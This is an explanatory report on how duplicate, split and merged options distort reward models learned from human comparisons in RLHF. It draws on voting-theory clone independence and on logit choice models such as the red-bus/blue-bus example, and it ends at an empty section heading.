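# How duplicated, split and merged options change the rewards learned from human comparisons

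## How human comparisons become a reward, and what counts as one option

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. Annotators look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a number, so that the responses people tend to pick get higher numbers. Finally, they adjust the language model until it mostly produces responses with high numbers. In this process, the developers also decide, often without noticing, what counts as one option, and in particular whether ten wordings of the same answer are ten options or one.

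Suppose a user asks a language model for a metaphor about time, and the model writes ten differently worded answers saying that time is a river and one saying that time is a weaver. The river metaphor makes up ten of the eleven options if each piece of text counts as an option, but only one of two if each idea does.

Real samples are about this lopsided. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 responses to this same request from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and there was a long tail of other images, including sculptors and pickpockets (the shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors). They were checking a claim by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, that such responses form two clusters, a large one about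 rivers and a smaller one about weavers. They found more variety than two clusters would suggest, but a single answer still dominated.

It is harder to say how common this is across other requests. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how similar the responses in each batch were. Average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of batches. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas also exceed 0.8, because they answer the same request. So a high similarity score is weak evidence that two responses give the same answer.

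### From samples to comparisons

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as starting with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample responses from it, ask people to choose among them, fit a reward model to the choices, and tune the language model to increase the learned reward. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

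*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI's team split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons, and averaged over the pairs from each prompt. Lambert points out that this averaging keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the fit.

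But it does nothing about repetition among responses to the same prompt. If eight of the nine responses were river sentences and one was a weaver sentence, 28 of the 36 comparisons would be between two river sentences, and only eight would compare a river sentence with the weaver sentence. The InstructGPT team removed near-duplicate prompts by looking for long shared openings, but that rule doesn't define when two responses count as one.

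### Value plus noise

To get from choices to numbers, a learner needs some account of how people choose. The usual one is random utility. Each response y has a fixed value, its reward r(y), and at the moment of choice the annotator's impression of it is that value plus some noise:

impression of y = r(y) + ε(y)

The annotator picks whichever response makes the stronger impression. How often x beats y then depends on the gap between their rewards and on the shape of the noise ε. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

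P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Here exp(z) means e raised to the power z. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The noise does not have to be Gumbel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the same derivation with Gaussian noise leads to Thurstone's older model.

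When people choose from a set S of several options, the same assumptions give the logit model:

P(x chosen from S) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)), with the sum running over every y in S

With two options in S, this is Bradley-Terry again. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explicitly assumes that the noise is independent across options and across people, and has the same distribution everywhere.

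"Noise" can mean carelessness, where one person answers the same question differently on different days, or disagreement between people. Sun and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry by giving each annotator a fixed but biased view of every response, so all the randomness comes from who happens to answer. Independence is then a strong assumption when the options are wordings of one answer, because someone who finds the river image stale will mark down all ten river sentences.

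Fitting the rewards means running the model backwards. For each comparison in which w beat l, the learner pays a logistic loss of

log(1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l))))

and it looks for the rewards that make the total as small as possible. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the observed choice, so minimising it is the same as finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. With only two options, and the weaver winning 60 comparisons out of 100, the best fit puts the weaver log(60/40), or about 0.41, above the river.

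These formulas depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it doesn't change the tuned policy either.

### From the reward to the policy

A policy, written π, is the probability distribution from which a language model generates its responses. Write π_base for the policy before tuning. Developers look for the π that maximises

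(average reward under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_base(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets how hard the reward can pull. The best policy has a closed form:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(βr(y))

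The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses, usually written Z, gives probabilities. If π* denotes the resulting policy, the objective equals (1/β) · (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

So tuning multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and 148 times as likely when β = 5. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) A small error in the reward can therefore become a large one in the policy, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Actual training only approximates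 this optimum.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the closed form so that the reward becomes (1/β) · log(π(y)/π_base(y)) plus a constant, then substitute this into the logistic loss to fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This method still depends on what counts as one option in a comparison.

### What an option is

Every formula above contains r(y), but the mathematics does not fix what y stands for. In this report, y is an option, meaning whatever the learner treats as one thing that people can compare. The individuation is the rule for deciding whether two items are one option or two. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) lists three reasonable choices for an option: an answer, a question together with its answer, or the language model that wrote the answer. "Answer" can also mean either a string of text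 or the substance that many strings share.

By default, most reward modelling counts each string, together with its prompt, as one option. The prompt is included because a good reply to one question can be a bad reply to another. Sun and colleagues point out that a given prompt-response pair typically appears in a single comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate reward for each pair. A neural network instead computes the reward from features of the text, so what it learns about one river sentence carries over to another to the extent that their features overlap.

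An option can also be a whole model. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from anonymous models, gives each model one Bradley-Terry score. In the data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 models share more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Models can be near-copies too, and in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) study dated versions of one model and different sizes of one generation. They note that a reward model scores an answer given its prompt, while the Arena scores a model across prompts, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

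Substance is the hardest of these to define. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of their 750 responses compared time to, and it found 37 different images. But 132 of the responses offered several metaphors, so one string can contain more than one answer. With automatic grouping, the count also depends on the method. On 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had gathered for the time prompt, one clustering method found more than 40 groups, a second found five and a third suggested four.

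Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider broader definitions of an option in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. An option could be any possible response, sampled or not. It could also be a probability distribution over responses, which would suit controversial questions where always giving the same reply seems unfair. Or it could be a full setting of the network's parameters, though they regard that as conceptually intractable.

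### Duplicating, splitting and merging

Three operations change the number of options without changing what people think of rivers and weavers.

Duplication adds an option that repeats one already there, such as a second river sentence on a list that has one river sentence and one weaver sentence. The new sentence is an exact clone if every annotator values it exactly as they value the original, and an approximate clone if it is only very close to the original on some stated measure. Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between embeddings as the measure, and give the example of a response in which a synonym replaces one adjective. Exact repeats of a string do occur. Jiang and colleagues found two of Alibaba's Qwen models producing the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. Such repeats are easy to find and remove before training, as Halpern and colleagues note, but paraphrases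 are harder to deal with.

Splitting divides one option into several without changing the text. For example, "the river answer" becomes ten options, one for each wording. The split matters only if it changes which comparisons are made, and it often does. A developer who draws comparison candidates evenly from a list of two options will draw the river answer half the time before the split and ten times out of eleven after it.

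Merging reverses a split by treating the ten river sentences as one option with one reward. Their results against the weaver are pooled, and comparisons between two river sentences are dropped because they would compare an option with itself. The merged reward cannot reflect any real differences among the ten, such as one being beautifully written and the other nine flat.

### Two questions about duplicates

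One might want a learner to give duplicates equal reward, and one might also want the rewards of all other options to stay the same when duplicates are added. These two properties are easy to confuse.

Procaccia and colleagues call a reward-learning method robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 that guarantees two things whenever someone adds a response within ε of an existing one. The new response and the existing one receive rewards at most δ apart, and the reward of every response that was already there changes by at most δ.

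Rewards are fixed only up to an additive constant, so the learner needs a convention for choosing among equivalent solutions. The standard learner that Procaccia and colleagues analyse penalises squared rewards, which makes the rewards average zero. Suppose the river has reward 1 and the weaver −1, and an exact clone of the river is added. If the gap stays at 2, keeping the average at zero moves both rivers to 2/3 and the weaver to −4/3. This shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the tuned probability of any string, because both depend only on the gaps between rewards.

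A learner can rate duplicate options equally, as it should, and still let the duplication change which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group voting on dinner, where 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and insists on listing them separately. Half of its supporters put one floor first and half put the other. If the option with the most first places wins, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

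The reverse also happens when a reward model favours long responses, a bias Lambert lists among the known problems of RLHF. Such a model will score a wordy river sentence above a terse one even if the weaver's reward is the same for both. Fitting by the logistic loss runs into the dinner problem for a different reason. With enough data and a separately fitted reward for each option, it ranks options by their Borda score, the average rate at which each one wins against the others, and every added duplicate changes the set of options in that average.

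## Independence of clones in voting theory

The Borda score comes from voting theory, where people have long worried about how near-copies of a candidate affect an election. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with a school election. Tideman, aged 12, was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, as a third candidate. Tideman won with 13 votes, although Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11 together made up 23 of the 36 votes cast.

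### Tideman's definition

Suppose each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. In Tideman's sense, a group of candidates is a set of clones if it has at least two members, leaves out at least one candidate, and no voter places an outsider between two members or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if two things hold whenever there is such a group:

- Some member of the group wins if and only if some member still wins after one of them withdraws.
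- A candidate outside the group wins if and only if that candidate still wins after a member of the group withdraws.

So if a river sentence beats a weaver sentence, adding a second river sentence may change which river sentence wins, but it must not make the weaver sentence win.

Clones in this voting sense need not be equally good. Every voter could think that a is superb and a′ is mediocre, and the two would still be clones as long as no voter ranks another candidate between them. Whether they are clones also depends on which other candidates are running. If a new candidate c enters and one voter ranks c between them, a and a′ stop being clones, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

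Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justify the word "clone" with a spatial picture in which candidates are points in a space of attributes and voters prefer some locations to others. No voter will rank a third candidate between two who occupy the same point. If the two occupy different points, some possible voter would rank another candidate between them, but that voter may not have taken part in the election. Two candidates who are adjacent on every ballot may therefore be nearly identical, but their adjacency doesn't prove it.

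When there are few candidates, adjacent rankings are weak evidence that voters see two candidates as similar. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that when voters rank m candidates, the average pair is adjacent on 2/m of the ballots, whatever the voters' preferences. With three candidates, that is two thirds. If five voters ranked three candidates at random, a given pair would be adjacent on every ballot, and therefore count as clones, about 13% of the time.

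Exact clones in reward learning meet a stricter condition than ordinary clones in voting theory, because every annotator values them equally. Tideman discusses a very similar concept, "perfect clones", which are candidates whom every voter would rank as tied.

### Clones can hurt their group or help it

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates like this:

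| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | a, a′, b |
| 35 | a′, a, b |
| 40 | b, a, a′ |

Here a and a′ are clones, and 60 voters prefer both of them to b. But those 60 votes split 25 to 35 between a and a′, so b wins with 40 votes. If a withdraws, a′ gets all 60 votes and wins.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a real vote with almost exactly these shares. In 1969, voters chose a name for a Canadian city that was about to be formed by a merger. "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for "Lakehead" and 8,377 for "The Lakehead", although the two wordings of the losing name took 60% of the vote between them. The ballots recorded only first choices, so we can't check whether every voter would have ranked the two Lakeheads next to each other. However, opinion polls had found that a majority preferred "The Lakehead" to "Thunder Bay".

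Borda's rule has the opposite problem. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. If 60 voters rank a above b and 40 rank b above a, then a wins by 60 points to 40. Now add b′ immediately below b on every ballot:

- a gets 2 points from each of 60 voters, which makes 120.
- b gets 1 point from each of 60 voters and 2 from each of 40, which makes 140.
- b′ gets 1 point from each of 40 voters, which makes 40.

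The minority's candidate now wins, though none of the 100 voters has changed their ranking of a and b. Adding b′ gave b an extra point from every voter, because they all rank b above b′, but it gave a an extra point only from the 60 voters who prefer a to both b and b′.

Clones hurt their group under plurality (vote splitting) and help it under Borda (teaming). A campaigner therefore wants lookalikes of the opponent on the ballot under plurality, and slightly worse lookalikes of their own candidate under Borda.

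Both effects depend on how voters order the clones. In the Borda example, if a share p of the voters rank b above b′, b gets 40 + 100p points while a stays at 120. So b overtakes a only if more than 80% of voters rank b above b′. If they split evenly, b and b′ get 90 points each and a wins. Plurality, by contrast, works best when all voters agree on the order of the clones. Goto (2026) points out in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* that a new clone takes no first places if every voter ranks it just below the original, so it can't split the vote.

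Goto considers every rule that awards points by position on the ballot and supposes that a fixed share of voters, neither all nor none, rank the original above its clone. With four or more candidates, the only such rule that always leaves the choice among the original candidates unchanged when a clone is added gives every position the same points, so everybody ties. Goto's test is stricter than Tideman's in one respect, since a winning candidate that is cloned must remain a winner itself, and it isn't enough for its clone to win.

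### How clones decide a contest between two others

Clones can also change the result without helping or hurting their own group. Tideman gives an example with 48 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

There are two pairs of clones, v with w and y with z. The majorities form a cycle in which v beats x by 33 votes to 15, x beats y by 32 to 16, and y beats v by 31 to 17.

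Copeland's rule elects the candidate who beats the most others head to head. The table compares it with Borda's rule, before and after w withdraws. The Borda scores in the table are sums of winning and losing margins, which rank the candidates in the same order as the usual points.

| Candidate | Copeland, all five | Copeland, without w | Borda, all five | Borda, without w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
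| v | 2 | 1 | −8 | −10 |
| w | 1 | – | −12 | – |
| x | 2 | 2 | −4 | 14 |
| y | 3 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 10 | −4 |

With all five candidates, y wins under both Borda and Copeland. Without w, x wins under Borda and ties with y under Copeland. Like v, w loses to y and beats x, so adding w gives y a third win and x a second defeat. Both rules add up a candidate's results against all its rivals, so duplicating a rival counts the result against it twice.

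This failure doesn't depend on how voters order the clones. If v and w had been exact clones, with all 48 voters considering them equal, adding w would still have changed the Borda winner from x to y.

### Why instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze pass

A voting rule that avoids sums can still be affected by clones. The minimax rule elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, and Tideman finds that it handles two clones correctly but can fail with three. In one example with 27 voters, three clones each beat an outsider by 15 to 12, but beat one another in a circle by margins of 5, 9 and 13. The outsider's worst defeat is by 3 votes, so the outsider wins despite losing to every other candidate. Tideman concludes that the clones' results against each other must not affect whether a clone or an outsider wins.

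In instant runoff voting, officials count first choices, eliminate the candidate with the fewest, and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. They repeat this until someone has a majority. In the plurality example above, a is eliminated first with 25 votes, those ballots move to a′, and a′ beats b by 60 to 40. The result would have been the same if a had not run.

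This works for any set of clones. Because clones are adjacent on every ballot, a clone that drops out passes its ballots to another clone for as long as one remains. The last one left holds exactly the ballots it would have held as the group's only candidate, so splitting the group can't get it knocked out early. The order in which outsiders go out doesn't change either, since an outsider with fewer votes than each clone also has fewer than all of them together. (Ties need some care, and Tideman deals with them by following every way of breaking them and letting a randomly chosen voter pick among the resulting winners.)

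Freeman, Brill and Conitzer study voting rules that repeatedly score candidates by their positions in voters' rankings and eliminate the lowest scorer. They show that single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when there is one seat, is the only such rule with an independence-of-clones property.

Tideman still had two objections to instant runoff. It can reject a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head to head. In the example just given, a beats b by 60 to 40 and a′ by 65 to 35 but is eliminated first. A candidate can also lose because a voter ranked them higher.

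**Ranked pairs.** Tideman proposed this rule to meet those objections. It has three steps:

1. List all the head-to-head results, from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock in each result, skipping any that contradicts the results already locked in.
3. Elect the candidate at the top of the ranking this produces.

In the 48-voter election without w, the count first accepts v over x (a margin of 18), then x over y and x over z (16 each). It skips y over v and z over v (14 each) because they would create a cycle, then accepts y over z (2), and v wins. When w joins, its margins against x, y and z are identical to v's, so its results are considered at the same points as v's and accepted or skipped in the same way. The result v over w, with a margin of 2, only determines the order of those two, and v still wins.

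That argument needs a way to order results with equal margins. In his original version, Tideman considered every possible order and declared a tie among all the candidates who finished first under any of them. He conjectured that this method was always independent of clones, but could prove it only when certain ties were absent.

Zavist and Tideman then found a counterexample with seven candidates and nine voters, in which ten pairwise results share a margin of 3. Processing those ten in one particular order places candidate b above two non-clones and its clone b′ below them. Another candidate, a, can then win, but a cannot win if b′ withdraws.

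Zavist and Tideman repair the rule by picking one voter and using that voter's ballot to order the tied pairs, first by the higher-placed candidate in each pair and then by the lower-placed one. The same ballot decides any tied head-to-head contest. Like every other voter, the chosen voter ranks b and b′ next to each other. They prove that no candidate outside a set of clones can then finish between two of the clones, and that the repaired rule is independent of clones in every case.

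Schulze's method compares candidates through chains of head-to-head results. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and one candidate finishes ahead of another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the 48-voter election, v beats x by 18 and x beats y by 16, so the chain from v to y through x has strength 16. The strongest chain back is y's direct win over v, with strength 14, so v finishes ahead of y. v also finishes ahead of x, because the strongest chain from v to x has strength 18 and the strongest chain back has strength 14.

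Adding w changes none of these numbers. A clone has the same margins against outsiders as the original, so replacing one with the other in a chain doesn't change the chain's strength. If a chain passes through several clones on its way to an outsider, removing everything before the last clone doesn't weaken it. Schulze's proof uses these substitutions in both directions to show that every comparison between the group and an outsider has the same result as before.

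All three guarantees require clones to be ranked directly next to each other on every ballot. Delemazure shows that with four or more candidates, none of the guarantees holds in general for near-clones.

### Which clone wins, and who gains from nominating it

Independence of clones determines whether a group of clones wins, but not which clone in the group wins. A stricter condition, composition consistency, determines both. Suppose we replace each set of clones with a single stand-in and apply the voting rule to the shortened list. If a stand-in wins, we then apply the same rule to only the clones it represents. A rule is composition-consistent if applying it directly to the full list always gives the same winners as these two steps.

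Instant runoff fails this test. In the plurality example, a would beat a′ by 65 to 35 in a vote between the two, but instant runoff on the full list elects a′. The 40 voters who put b first prefer a to a′, but their ballots stay with b throughout the count, so that preference doesn't affect the result.

Schulze's basic method fails too. In the 48-voter election, v beats w by 25 to 23, but a chain of strength 14 runs between them through x and y in each direction, so the method declares them joint winners. Schulze also gives a version with extra tie-breaking, under which a clone that would lose among the clones alone can't win. Ranked pairs with the one-voter tie-break avoids this failure, because Zavist and Tideman also prove that it keeps clones together in an order it could have given them on their own.

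The difference matters for strategic nomination, which means choosing who stands in order to change who wins. Schulze recounts a 2020 race for the Florida State Senate in which José Javier Rodríguez lost by 48.51% to 48.53% after a candidate named Alex Rodríguez, nominated to split the vote, took 2.96%. Independence of clones protects a group against this tactic when the added candidate is a true clone. Schulze adds that suitable lookalike politicians are hard to find, whereas anyone can write many nearly identical proposals. Nearly identical responses from a language model are also easy to produce in large numbers.

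But independence of clones still lets a candidate outside the group change which clone wins. Under instant runoff, supporters of a′ in the example have a reason to encourage b to stand, because a wins if b does not stand and a′ wins if b does. This happens even though b loses whenever a′ also stands. Under composition consistency, candidates outside the group cannot influence which clone represents it. For the time metaphors, independence of clones would keep the number of river sentences from affecting the choice between river and weaver. Composition consistency would also keep the presence of a weaver sentence from affecting which river sentence is best.

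One could give any voting rule either property by first finding the clones, holding a contest among them, and keeping only the winner before applying the rule. Tideman considered this approach but rejected it as lacking coherence, because the outcome can change abruptly. If a single voter moves another candidate between a and a′, the two are no longer clones, and a Borda count that had treated them as one candidate now counts both in full.

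### Arrow's condition covers every third option

The 60/40 reversal under Borda is also a standard example of how Borda violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (Arrow's IIA). *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way, with two voters who prefer red to blue and three who prefer blue to red. After green is added just below red on every ballot, Borda gives red 7 points and blue 6. Goto uses the same 7 to 6 result to show that Borda is not independent of clones.

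Both are right. Arrow's IIA requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two, and none of the five voters has changed how they rank red and blue. (Luce's condition of the same name is about ratios of choice probabilities.) Tideman's condition also applies, because green is a clone of red.

The two conditions come apart when the third option is not a clone. Reduce the 48-voter election to v, x and y:

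| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 17 | v, x, y |
| 15 | x, y, v |
| 16 | y, v, x |

No two of these candidates are adjacent on every ballot, so there are no clones and independence of clones doesn't constrain the result. Ranked pairs elects v. If every voter moves x to the bottom of the ballot, y wins even though nobody's ranking of v and y has changed, which violates Arrow's IIA. The winner also changes from v to y if x withdraws.

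Any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates stand, including ranked pairs, must sometimes change its winner when a loser withdraws. In a three-candidate circle like this one, every candidate loses to another. Whoever wins, removing the candidate they beat leaves a two-way race that they would lose. Arrow's theorem is more general. Suppose there are three or more options, and a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking, satisfies Arrow's IIA, and ranks x above y whenever every voter does. Then the rule copies the ranking of one fixed voter.

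Zavist and Tideman suggest viewing independence of clones as a weaker form of consistency across lists of candidates. No practical rule can choose consistently across all lists, but some can do so across lists that differ only in their clones.

Other conditions fall between these two. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a clone-independent rule that also satisfies a condition called immunity to spoilers. Suppose candidate a would win without candidate b, and more voters prefer a to b than b to a. Then adding b must not make both of them lose, whether or not b is a clone of another candidate. In the three-way circle, adding x makes y lose, and x loses too, but immunity to spoilers allows this because a majority prefers x to y.

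## Choices among several options and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Voting rules start from complete rankings, but a reward learner may have data only on which option somebody picked from a list. The standard model for learning from such choices is the logit model, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(r), and r is the option's reward. This model satisfies an independence condition that sounds much like the ones voting theorists ask for, but the condition makes the learned rewards wrong when a list contains duplicates.

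### What the logit formula implies

Take two options x and y from a set S. The logit model divides exp(r(x)) and exp(r(y)) by the same sum over S, so the sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

P(x chosen from S) / P(y chosen from S) = exp(r(x) − r(y))

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so the ratio between the two probabilities is the same whatever other options are on the list. This property is called Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (Luce's IIA).

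Suppose people choose the weaver metaphor over the river metaphor 60% of the time, a ratio of 3 to 2. If we add a sculptor metaphor with the same reward as the river, the logit model gives the weaver 3/7 of the choices and the river and the sculptor 2/7 each. The ratio of weaver to river is still 3 to 2, because both lose the same fraction of their share to the sculptor.

Luce's IIA also implies the logit formula. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) recounts how Luce started from the condition and derived the formula. Suppose every option has some chance of winning, and choose any option as a reference. Let v(x) be the ratio of x's probability to the reference option's, which IIA makes the same in every set. Probabilities within a set must then be proportional to v, and since they add up to 1, x's probability is v(x) divided by the sum of v over the set. Setting r(x) = log v(x) gives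 the logit formula.

Anyone who fits a logit model assumes Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They also assume Gumbel noise, since McFadden proved that the logit formula requires it, as Train (2003) recounts in *Logit*.

The condition is attractive because it lets rewards carry over from one list to another, so a learner that knows r can predict choices from a new list. But choices between two options can't test these predictions, because Luce's IIA compares the same two options across different lists. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves that Gumbel noise and at least one other kind of independent noise produce the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, but only Gumbel noise also produces the logit probabilities for triples. So even if Bradley-Terry fits millions of pairwise comparisons perfectly,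 a developer still wouldn't know whether the logit model holds for lists of three.

### Red buses and blue buses

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected that Luce's IIA gives the wrong answer when some options are very similar. Debreu's example used recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, but the best-known version is about buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical to the red one except for its colour.

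| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, according to the logit model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, as one would expect | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The blue bus should take half of the red bus's passengers and none of the drivers, as *Debreu's choice model* describes. In the logit model, it takes a third of each group. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the car and the buses equal travel times and makes utility depend only on travel time. All three options then have the same value, and the model has no information about which two are alike. With ten colours of bus, it would predict that only one commuter in eleven drives.

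A reward learner works in the opposite direction, from choices to rewards, and makes the corresponding mistake. Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, starts with a town where 50% of people take the train, 25% a red bus and 25% a blue bus. The logit model reproduces these shares exactly if the train's reward is log 2 (about 0.69) higher than each bus's. If the blue bus then stops running, we would expect its passengers to switch to the red bus, giving train and bus equal shares, but the fitted rewards predict twice as many people on the train as on the bus. The train's fitted reward was higher only because bus passengers were split between two colours.

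This can even reverse the order of two rewards. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives an example with a train and three buses of different colours. When the train is paired with any one bus, the train gets 40% of the choices and the bus gets 60%. When all four are available, the train still gets 40%, but each bus gets 20%. A logit model fitted to the pairs gives each bus a reward 0.41 higher than the train's, while one fitted to the choices among all four gives the train a reward 0.69 higher than each bus's.

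Replacing the Gumbel noise with something else isn't enough to fix this. McFadden explains why with a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. People are indifferent on average within every pair, so they choose each option half the time. When all three are available, they choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time.

McFadden considers every model in which the choice probabilities depend only on one average value per option. In any such model, if the pony is chosen more often than the first bicycle from the full list, it must also be chosen over the second bicycle more often than the first bicycle is. But the pony and the first bicycle are each chosen over the second bicycle half the time, so no such model can fit these choices, however its noise is distributed. For example, independent Gaussian noise also gives three equally valued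 options a probability of 1/3 each.

These models leave out what the two bicycles have in common. Some people like animals and others like machines, and someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other. Impressions of the two bicycles are therefore correlated across people, which independent noise rules out. Nested logit is one of several models that allow this correlation.

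Duplicates don't distort choice probabilities under the logit model if every option has the same number of them. Yellott imagines a choice between coffee, tea and milk, then replaces each drink with k identical cups of it. The logit probability of choosing coffee doesn't change, because k multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Yellott also proves that, among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only those with Gumbel noise always have this property. With Gaussian noise, adding the same number of cups of every drink would increase the favourite drink's share. Under the logit model, duplicates therefore cause no distortion if there are ten river sentences and ten weaver sentences, but they do if there are ten of one and one of the other.

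Independence of irrelevant alternatives can also fail when no two options are duplicates. Gul and colleagues describe a large airline that flies to two destinations and two small airlines that each fly to a different one of them. Travellers are equally likely to want either destination and don't care which airline they use. If only the large airline and one small airline are available, the large one gets 3/4 of the choices, because it gets all the travellers to one destination and half of those to the other. The logit model therefore predicts that the large airline will get 3/5 when all three are available. It actually gets 1/2, because it now shares the travellers to each destination with a small airline.

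The two small airlines together duplicate the large one, though neither does so alone. A response with both a river and a weaver metaphor would be like the large airline, because it would compete with river sentences for some readers and with weaver sentences for others.

### Why an independence condition causes the error

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, applied this objection to RLHF. In their example, a language model guesses somebody's favourite pet, and people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each has probability 1/2. If "feline" is added, the logit model gives each word 1/3. But "feline" means the same as "cat", so dog lovers should still choose "dog" and cat lovers should split between the other two words, which gives "dog" 1/2 and "cat" and "feline" 1/4 each. Xu and colleagues argue that people's choices between texts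 generally violate Luce's IIA, because almost any text has near-equivalents.

In voting theory, Borda and plurality are problematic because they fail an independence condition. The logit model does satisfy one, Luce's IIA, but people's choices violate it, so fitting the model to those choices gives inaccurate rewards.

No choice model can satisfy Luce's IIA and also be unaffected by duplicates. Suppose people choose "cat" c times as often as "dog" when only those two are available. If we add "feline", an exact duplicate of "cat", people should choose it as often as "cat". Luce's IIA requires them to keep choosing "cat" c times as often as "dog", so they choose "cat" or "feline" 2c times as often as "dog". But if the duplicate makes no difference to "dog", they must choose "cat" or "feline" only c times as often. Both can be true only if c is zero.

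Some claims about RLHF look contradictory because different conditions share the name IIA. Xu and colleagues attribute RLHF's errors to its assumption of IIA, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues report an experiment in which RLHF violates IIA. In that experiment, they trained policies on synthetic preferences in which a majority preferred blue to red. The policy almost always chose blue when the data contained only those two options, but almost always chose red once green was added.

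Any one fitted reward model predicts the same ratio of red's probability to blue's on every list, so it satisfies Luce's IIA. But adding green changes the data, and a model fitted to the new data gives red and blue different rewards than before. The reversal violates Arrow's IIA, which applies to the method that turns people's preferences into rewards.

A group can also violate Luce's IIA when each person in it satisfies the condition. This can happen in what Xu and colleagues call soft choice models, in which each type of person follows a logit model with their own rewards. Suppose dog lovers give "dog" a reward of 3 and "cat" and "feline" 0, while cat lovers give "cat" and "feline" 3 and "dog" 0. In a group with equal numbers of each, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" lowers the share of "dog" from 50% to about 47%. A single logit model for the whole group would predict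 a fall to 33%. Most reward models are fitted to choices pooled from many annotators, so this problem affects them even if the logit model describes every annotator correctly.

### How a longer list can reverse the learned reward

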